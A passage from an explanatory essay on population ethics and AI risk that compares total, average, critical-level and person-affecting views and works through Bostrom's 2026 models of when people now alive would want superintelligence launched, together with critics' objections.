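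The average view also behaves differently when our choices affect only a small part of everyone who ever lives. Suppose N people with average wellbeing b exist whatever we do, and we add n people with wellbeing w. The average rises by

n × (w − b) / (N + n)

If N is much larger than n, this is close to n × (w − b) / N. Each new life then counts in proportion to how far w exceeds b. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves results of this kind for a wide range of views.

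*Critical-level views* apply such a threshold directly by counting an additional life as its wellbeing minus a fixed level, α (alpha). If α is above zero, adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its original form. However, a large enough population with lives just above α is still better than any smaller population of very happy people. The Sadistic Conclusion also returns. With α at 2, adding a hundred people at 1 unit each lowers the value of the world by 100, while adding one person at −50 lowers it by 52. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* argues that no view of this type can avoid all such conclusions.

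On a critical-level view, a catastrophe that leaves survivors can be worse than extinction. If AI reduced humanity to permanent subjection, and each life were worth 1 unit when the critical level α was 2, every new generation would make the world worse, even though its members would be glad to be alive. On the total view, the same future is better than extinction.

Parfit hoped for a theory that avoided all such problems. Several philosophers have since proved *impossibility theorems*, which show that no theory can satisfy certain sets of attractive requirements at once, so every view has some implication that most people find hard to believe. Some philosophers conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion is the least bad of these implications, and that our intuitions about huge populations are unreliable.

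### Counting only people who would exist anyway

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Thornley illustrates the idea's appeal with a choice between two gifts of $4,500. One would save a child from malaria, and the child would live another 70 years. The other would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would bring 10¹⁷ lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds 700 expected years of good life. Yet many people would save the child, who already exists.

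The strict version of the idea counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. It leaves out almost everyone born a century from now, because their existence depends on our choices. On this view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people who count. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion in "What's wrong with human extinction?" (2017), whose abstract appears in *Extinction* (2023). She argued from contractualism, a theory that judges acts by whether each person affected could reasonably object. On her account, the pain, death and psychological trauma of existing people count against extinction, but the loss of future births and of civilisation does not. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence likewise counts only people now alive.

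The strict view has trouble with choices about a distant future. Greaves imagines a choice between a future population in bliss and a different population of the same size in hell. Nobody would exist in both cases, so on the strict view neither outcome is worse, which is absurd.

Even Narveson's neutrality is hard to make precise. The philosopher John Broome considered the idea that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Adding a person with a wellbeing of 5 would then be as good as adding nobody, and so would adding the same person with a wellbeing of 100. It would follow that 5 is as good for that person as 100. Some philosophers avoid this result by saying that worlds with different populations cannot be ranked at all, but then a world of bliss would not be better than a world of hell with one more inhabitant.

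Thornley rejects person-affecting views for another reason. He argues that in imaginary cases where one person splits into two, these views either face the same kinds of problem as the total view or stop being about particular people.

### The Asymmetry

Few people are neutral about creating someone whose life would be nothing but suffering. The *Asymmetry* is the view that we have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) explains that this view is usually motivated by the idea of complaints. Someone we create who suffers terribly has a complaint against us, but if we decline to create someone who would have been happy, nobody exists to complain.

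The hardest case for this reasoning is an ordinary future. However well things go, some later people will have terrible lives, for instance because of painful genetic diseases. These people will have a complaint if humanity continues, whereas the happy people who would never be born if it died out could not complain. The reasoning therefore seems to give us a duty to let humanity die out. Thomas avoids this conclusion by using the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The happiness of later people might justify continuing the species, despite the few who will suffer, without requiring us to do so. Mogensen defends a similar position, which he calls the *Non-Requiring View+*.

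The Asymmetry's implications for AI also depend on whether it is *hard* or *soft*, and *narrow* or *wide*. The hard version forbids creating happy people if doing so imposes any cost on people who would exist anyway, while the soft version permits it. On the narrow version, replacing one set of future people with a happier set does not count as an improvement that we owe to anyone. On the wide version it does, as it would under the Same Number Quality Claim.

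Thomas sketches a wide and hard version for risky choices. To compare two options, we add up the effects on the people who will exist either way. Among everyone else, we compare equal expected numbers of people from each option. We count any extra people in one option only if their lives would be bad.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Ten people are alive now, each with a remaining life worth 6 units. If they hold back an AI, a hundred people will be born later, with lives worth 6.8 units each. If they go ahead, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies at once, and otherwise a hundred different people will be born, with lives worth 6.9 units each. By going ahead, the ten living people lose an expected 6 units in total, and the expected number of later people falls from 100 to 90. The ten missing people would have had good lives, so their absence counts for nothing. The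 other ninety each gain 0.1 units, or 9 in all.

| View | Net value of going ahead |
|---|---|
| Total view | −65 |
| Strict person-affecting view, or narrow Asymmetry | −6 |
| Thomas's wide Asymmetry | +3 |

On the wide version, the gains that later people would get from faster progress count in full, but the risk that none of them will exist counts only for the deaths it would cause among people now alive. With ten thousand later people instead of a hundred, going ahead would be better by 894 units. The case for taking the risk gets stronger as the number of later people grows, which many people will take as a reason to reject the wide version. It is also the version on which the slowed-progress claim is strongest relative to the missed-danger claim.

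Under every version of these views, miserable lives count fully. Thomas concludes that many of the views support sacrifices now to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives. A permanent tyranny run with AI is one way such lives could come about.

All these views count harm to people now alive. The table shows what the effects on later generations add to it.

| View | Extinction | Catastrophe with survivors | Forgone growth |
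|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Loss of all later wellbeing, usually the largest loss | Loss of wellbeing through poorer lives and fewer births | Loss of the extra wellbeing |
| Average | Bad if later lives would have raised the average, but the loss is limited | Bad, because it lowers the average | Bad, because it lowers the average |
| Critical-level | Bad if later lives would have been above α, good if below | Worse than extinction if lives stay below α | Loss of the extra wellbeing |
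| Strict person-affecting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wide Asymmetry | Nothing | Poorer lives count, missing births do not | Loss of the extra wellbeing |
| Narrow Asymmetry | Nothing | Counts only if lives are miserable | Nothing |

### Reasons to want humanity to continue

Half of the views in the table give no weight to the people who would never be born because of extinction, but they allow other reasons to care about it. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems different because nobody would outlive the people it killed.

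The philosopher Johann Frick thinks that humanity itself is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art, a culture or a natural wonder is. As Fanciullo summarises the argument, anyone who responds properly to such value will want to preserve it. We can regret the loss of a language without thinking that we owe anything to the people who would have spoken it. Frick's view gives us a reason to prevent extinction without a duty to create as many happy people as possible, so it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

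Samuel Scheffler bases his argument on what living people care about. He asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. He expects that many of our projects, such as curing cancer or improving a tradition, would come to seem pointless. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that the survival of the human race matters more to us, in one specific sense, than our own survival, since we manage to lead meaningful lives knowing that we will die.

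If Scheffler is right, people now alive bear part of the cost of an extinction that happens after their deaths, but only if they know it is coming. Such an extinction is therefore a loss even on the strict person-affecting view. Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of particular people, namely the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will one day favour ending the species, so our descendants will face a conflict between the two kinds of reason.

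Neither Frick's argument nor Scheffler's gives much support to the slowed-progress claim. Humanity and its traditions would survive if progress stopped, though with less money than if it had continued. People who dedicate their lives to curing a disease would have some reason to regret a delay, but the delay would not make their work pointless.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Every view has implausible implications, so it makes sense to be unsure which is correct. Greaves and Ord examine a way of acting under this uncertainty, called *expected moral value*. For each option, we multiply its value on each view by how likely we think that view is to be right, then add up the results.

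Suppose that people can take a risk that benefits only those now alive. If they refuse, each gives up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing, but the chance of imminent extinction falls by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people in each century, 70 trillion people are still to come. Refusing therefore saves an expected 700 million lives, while the wellbeing given up equals that of seven million lives. On the total view, the case for refusing is 99 times as strong as the case for taking the risk on a person-affecting view. Someone who thinks the total view only one-fiftieth as likely to be right as the person-affecting view should still refuse.

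The total view dominates because the value at stake on it grows without limit as the number of future people grows. On the rival views that Greaves and Ord consider, the loss from refusing the sacrifice stays the same or approaches a ceiling. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the total view would outweigh its rival even for someone who thought it only a thousandth as likely. But if the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, as in Thorstad's example, the expected number of future people would be only about 28 billion. Lowering the risk would then save an expected 280,000 lives, too few to justify the sacrifice even on the total view.

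Critical-level views complicate the result. Someone who gives 40% credence to the total view and 10% to a view with critical level α should act as if they had 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5. If future lives seemed likely to fall below that level, the method would count against a larger population.

The method also needs a common unit for comparing theories. Suppose one world has 4 people with 50 units each, and another has 16 people with 25 units each. The larger world is better by 200 on the total view, and the smaller one is better by 25 on the average view. If we have half our credence in each view, the larger world comes out ahead. But the average view doesn't specify how its units compare with those of the total view, and if we multiplied its units by a million, the smaller world would come out ahead. One solution is to assume that a benefit to someone who already exists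 has the same value under every theory, and Greaves and Ord's factor of 99 depends on this. Another is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence on the result, which makes it much harder for the total view to dominate.

Critics object that the method lets an unlikely theory determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. Greaves and Ord compare the problem to a mugger who has no weapon but promises a huge reward in return for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. The method also leads people to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion even if they think the total view is almost certainly false.

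Greaves and Ord reply that most practical cases are more like insurance. People sensibly insure their homes against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening, and Greaves and Ord think nobody should put the chance of the total view, or something close to it, much below 1%. They still think it is reasonable to reject the method. But under the main alternative, which is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, someone whose favourite theory has only a 10% chance of being right could choose an option that they are 90% sure is much worse.

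The comparison with insurance works best when the number of future lives at stake is moderate. With 10³⁶ future lives, the estimate for a settled Milky Way, even a one in a billion credence in the total view would decide the choice. Letting so small a credence decide is hard to distinguish from giving in to Pascal's mugger.

The result also has a gap when applied to AI, because Greaves and Ord assume that taking the risk benefits only people now alive, and they set aside theories whose rankings can run in circles, as the Asymmetry's seem to. If going ahead would also make later people better off, the stakes on Thomas's wide version of the Asymmetry also grow with the size of the future. In the example with ten living people, each additional later person adds 0.59 units to the case for holding back on the total view and 0.09 units to the case for going ahead on the wide Asymmetry. With a very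 large future, someone unsure which of these two views is right would do better to hold back unless they thought the wide Asymmetry more than six and a half times as likely to be right as the total view.

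## If only people now alive count

On the strict person-affecting view, the costs of a catastrophe and of a delay both fall on people already alive. Bostrom worked out in 2026 when those people would want superintelligence to arrive if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. Under many of his assumptions, they would want it soon, even at a risk of catastrophe that most people would find shocking.

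Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months. Similarly, everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

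If only people now alive count, the harm from slowing down falls mostly on those who die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence could have saved all of them, a five-year delay would lead to over 300 million deaths, and most of those people would lose centuries of life. People who survived until the launch would lose little, and losses to later generations would not count. The 300 million figure is an upper limit, because new treatments need trials, factories and clinics before they save anyone.

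### Forty years against fourteen hundred

In the simplest model, people today have 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom got this by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73, and rounding. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would face the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

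(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life were also twice as good.

The 97% figure reflects only average life expectancy. At a risk of 96%, launching raises that average from 40 years to 56, because a 4% chance of living 1,400 years outweighs a 96% chance that everyone dies that day. When a commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the model justified such gambles, Bostrom replied that calling 97% "acceptable" would risk being highly misleading. The model also compares launching now only with never launching, so it can't show whether waiting a few years would be better than either.

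The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only the richest 1% did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the limit would fall from 97% to 25%. Bostrom mentions that the citizens of a leading country might gain more than others, but sets such questions aside.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Until the launch, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years.

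Suppose the risk is 30% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes 3 percentage points of risk. It also means that 2.5% of people die before the launch, and 70% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is about 1.8 points. Waiting is better. If the risk is 15%, a year's wait removes 1.5 points and loses about 2.1, so launching is better. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

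(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks, about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. The table gives the break-even risk from this formula and some of Bostrom's results for how long to wait.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
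|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If safety research is very productive, most of the risk reduction comes early, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless. A commenter who re-ran the model found that when the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, not the 14.3 in the published table.

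These results depend heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which comes from spreading the risk of death evenly over the average person's remaining 40 years. Most of that risk comes late in those years, so the model makes the next few years look three times as deadly as they are. The 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8% of the world's population. With a death rate of 0.8% and safety improving by 10% a year, the formula implies that it is best to launch only once the risk is down to about 6%. Starting from 20%, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true wait would be a little shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

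### Discounting, better lives and caution

The models so far give a year of life equal weight whenever it comes. With pure time preference (ρ) of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth 32.6 years of present life, and 40 expected years are worth 18.2. The life expected after a successful launch is then worth less than twice what people have now, rather than 35 times as much, and the highest risk worth taking to avoid never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting favours delay here because most of the extra years are far away, while a failed launch would take away the years just ahead. The choice of 1,400 years, which Bostrom described as somewhat arbitrary, then hardly matters, because even an endless life would be worth only 33.3 years.

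Discounting has the opposite effect if life also becomes much better. The better years would start soon after the launch, so waiting postpones them, which impatient people dislike. The table shows the best wait when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The figures are Bostrom's, except for the 9.2, which comes from applying his formula.

| ρ | Life after launch no better than now | Twice as good |
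|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

The formulas in his appendix give the point at which the effect reverses. Discounting favours haste if life after the launch is better than life now by a factor of more than

1 + (m₀ − m₁) / r

If the risk falls by 10% a year, life has to become 1.23 times as good, so a modest improvement is enough. If it falls by only 1% a year, life has to become about 3.4 times as good.

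The prospect of better lives justifies only a limited amount of haste. With ρ at 3% and the risk falling by 10% a year, people should not launch while the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards. Better lives after the launch would make dying before it a greater loss, but they would make a failed launch a greater loss in the same proportion.

Bostrom then allows for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, which suggests that an extra decade means less to someone who already expects centuries. He models this with a curvature of 0.26 over years of life, which is based on health economics research and is separate from γ, the curvature for income. With ρ at 3%, life twice as good after the launch and safety improving by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 6.7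 to 8.4 years if the risk is 50%, and from zero to 1.1 years if it is 20%. However, nobody has measured how people would value an extra thousand years, so using 0.26 here means extrapolating far beyond the lifespans it is based on.

Even with this caution, the recommended launches are dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 20.6% chance that everyone will die. If the risk falls by 50% a year instead, that chance is about 4%. Someone who also cares about later generations would have a strong reason to keep waiting.

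### A short pause once the system exists

The calculations so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much faster once they can study the finished system, and that progress will then slow as they run out of easy problems. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

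The first 0.3 years of a pause cut the risk by about 30%, and the following year brings the total cut to nearly half. A 20% starting risk falls to 14% after about four months and to 10.5% after 1.3 years, the best time to launch in the model. Another five years would lower the risk only to about 8%, which would not make up for the deaths and postponed benefits in the meantime. If the starting risk is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years.

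If safety improves fastest after the system exists, people may want to build it sooner and then pause, which is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, safety would improve by 5% a year in that time, and an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk of extinction. If developers can't speed up, the best plan is to launch about nine months after the system is ready, with a risk of about 9.4%. If they could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and then launch, with a risk of 10.5%. Launch would come about four and a half years earlier, and the risk of extinction would be about one percentage point higher.

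The advice to hurry depends on these rates, which are guesses. It also depends on developers actually pausing, though competition may push them to launch immediately. Bostrom treats the timing as if a single planner controlled it, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could fail, which is another reason not to read the best dates as instructions.

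The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate from ordinary causes. If medicine had already cut that rate to the level expected after launch, the best pause for a system with a starting risk of 50% would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3, or about 15 years if ρ were 1.5%. If weaker AI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause for a system with a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the death rate is more likely to be a rise, since new medicines take years to reach people.

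Several commenters objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary research is to lengthen lives. That matters because the prospect of longer lives would alone be enough to change people's choices. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90%, waiting 50 years for a much safer launch would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today. He accepted in the discussion that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, but noted that progress had been slow so far.

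### Safety tests

In practice nobody will know the starting risk, so in the last model Bostrom supposes that it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with 20% risk eight times out of ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them.

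The tests are still useful for spotting very dangerous systems. By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers that average to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best policy is to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

| | Average wait, no tests | Average wait, tests | Average risk at launch, no tests | Average risk at launch, tests |
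|---|---|---|---|---|
| System already exists | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| System exists in five years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

Both cases assume that safety improves by 10% a year during the slower stretches, and in both the tests make people now alive better off. But in the first case they do so by allowing earlier launches that are slightly more dangerous on average. So if the people using a better safety test cared only about themselves, it could raise the chance of extinction even when they all used it sensibly.

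### Who among the living gains from haste

Even if later generations don't count, the best launch date differs among people now alive. Those who will probably die soon may not live to see a safer launch, while younger people have more time to wait. The table applies Bostrom's formula, without discounting, to people with different remaining life expectancies, assuming the risk falls by 10% a year.

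| Expected years left | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

The formula understates the conflict between healthy young people and those close to death, because it gives each person a constant death rate. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so waiting doesn't reduce their chance of survival until ageing sets in. Someone with terminal cancer may have only months to live.

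People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom expects them to favour an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of fairness do, therefore makes the best launch date earlier. Although poor countries have younger populations, people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, which also favours an earlier date.

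The result depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, the old get extra weight and the best date is earlier. If it is having lived only a short time so far, the young get extra weight and the best date is later. Bostrom rejects the second idea. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and one dose of a drug could let either live to 50, the 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. Bostrom prefers to look at total lifespan, which in rich countries probably favours the old, because today's children can expect decades of medical progress that people now around 80 will miss.

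On the "full cup" view, a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more. This would make the best launch date much later, because the old would have little to gain from a launch and the young might lose the years they could otherwise expect. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people want to go on living. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

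Old people may still prefer a later date for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out, because young people may want an earlier date for the sake of their parents and grandparents. That seems right for relatives who are already alive. But a grandmother may also care about great-grandchildren who haven't been born yet, and they can't care about her in return. Once people's concerns extend to the unborn, they no longer cancel out and, on balance, favour waiting.

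### Objections to counting only the living

Many readers thought that the choice of who counts settled the answer in advance. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that if you assume humanity should gamble on immortality for the current generation, and that only AI can provide it, the recommendation to gamble follows trivially. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on very slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

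Bostrom answered that the paper's subtitle limits it to existing people, and that he would not defend the view that only they count, either as correct or as his overall position. Philosophers often work out what a theory implies without endorsing it. He sees it as one component of a fuller view, or as one faction in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where rival moral theories bargain over what to do. Habryka replied that the paper often drops the condition, for instance by calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if later people don't count.

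A second objection is that even if only the living matter, they care about more than their own years of life. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but said that the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had left for later. He also doubted that this wish has much influence on governments, which spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future and often leave later generations in debt. Another commenter supported him by citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

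Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. One commenter re-ran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone born later. With a starting risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case examined. People would be giving up many years, but out of an enormous expected gain, and the model exaggerates how many people would die during the wait.

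A third objection concerns the difference between killing everyone and killing most people. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter inferred that, under the simple model, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find horrifying. To anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, the original gamble is even worse, because it might leave no one to have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to advance is not, and that it would leave people with extremely unequal lives. This is a fair reply about killing, but it doesn't address the loss of descendants.

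In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. The comparison with surgery supports him, because a patient decides whether to have the operation. Bostrom told Kulveit that we can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the actual process probably won't be the most legitimate one. Even a world vote would protect later generations only as far as the voters cared about them.

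Häggström also called the disclaimer about existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom present the case for haste and then say that he was only exploring a view. He blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one that includes later generations for a future that may never come. He fears that people such as Amodei will read the paper as encouragement. The criticism is about how people may use the paper, not its arithmetic, but the worry is reasonable, because people are more likely to repeat a slogan about moving swiftly than the conditions attached to it.

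Other commenters noted that the models leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. People now alive would be among the victims, so the omission matters even if only they count. If a failed launch meant 40 years of a life as bad as present life is good, the limit in the simple model would fall only from 97% to about 94%. If the servitude lasted 1,400 years, it would fall to about 49%. Bostrom mentions, however, that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people might rationally accept an even higher chance of launching one.

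### From ten million years to eight months

In 2003 Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. In his 2026 model, with no discounting and a risk of about 20%, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months. Nearly all of the difference arises because the 2003 estimate counted future generations and the 2026 model counts only people now alive. A year's delay loses a billionth of a billion-year future, but in the 2026 model 2.5% of people now alive die because of it.

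According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, he already held that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed", because people now alive may die before advanced technology can save them. His 2026 paper adds numbers to that idea but does not change his earlier conclusion for anyone who counts later generations equally.

The table applies both ways of counting to a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. It leaves out discounting and improvements in quality of life. The last two rows include a billion years of future generations, on the assumption that a successful launch ends all other existential dangers.

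| Who counts | Launch once risk is below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 2.5% dying each year | 19% | 8 months |
| People now alive, 0.8% dying each year | 6% | 11 years |
| All generations, with another existential danger of 0.2% a year | 1.9% | 23 years |
| All generations, with no other danger | About 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

The waits calculated for all generations assume that safety research keeps improving at the same pace for decades, which is doubtful. If progress stopped after ten years, the risk would stay at about 7%. With a separate danger of 0.2% a year, waiting any longer would do more harm than good, whether we count only people now alive or all generations.
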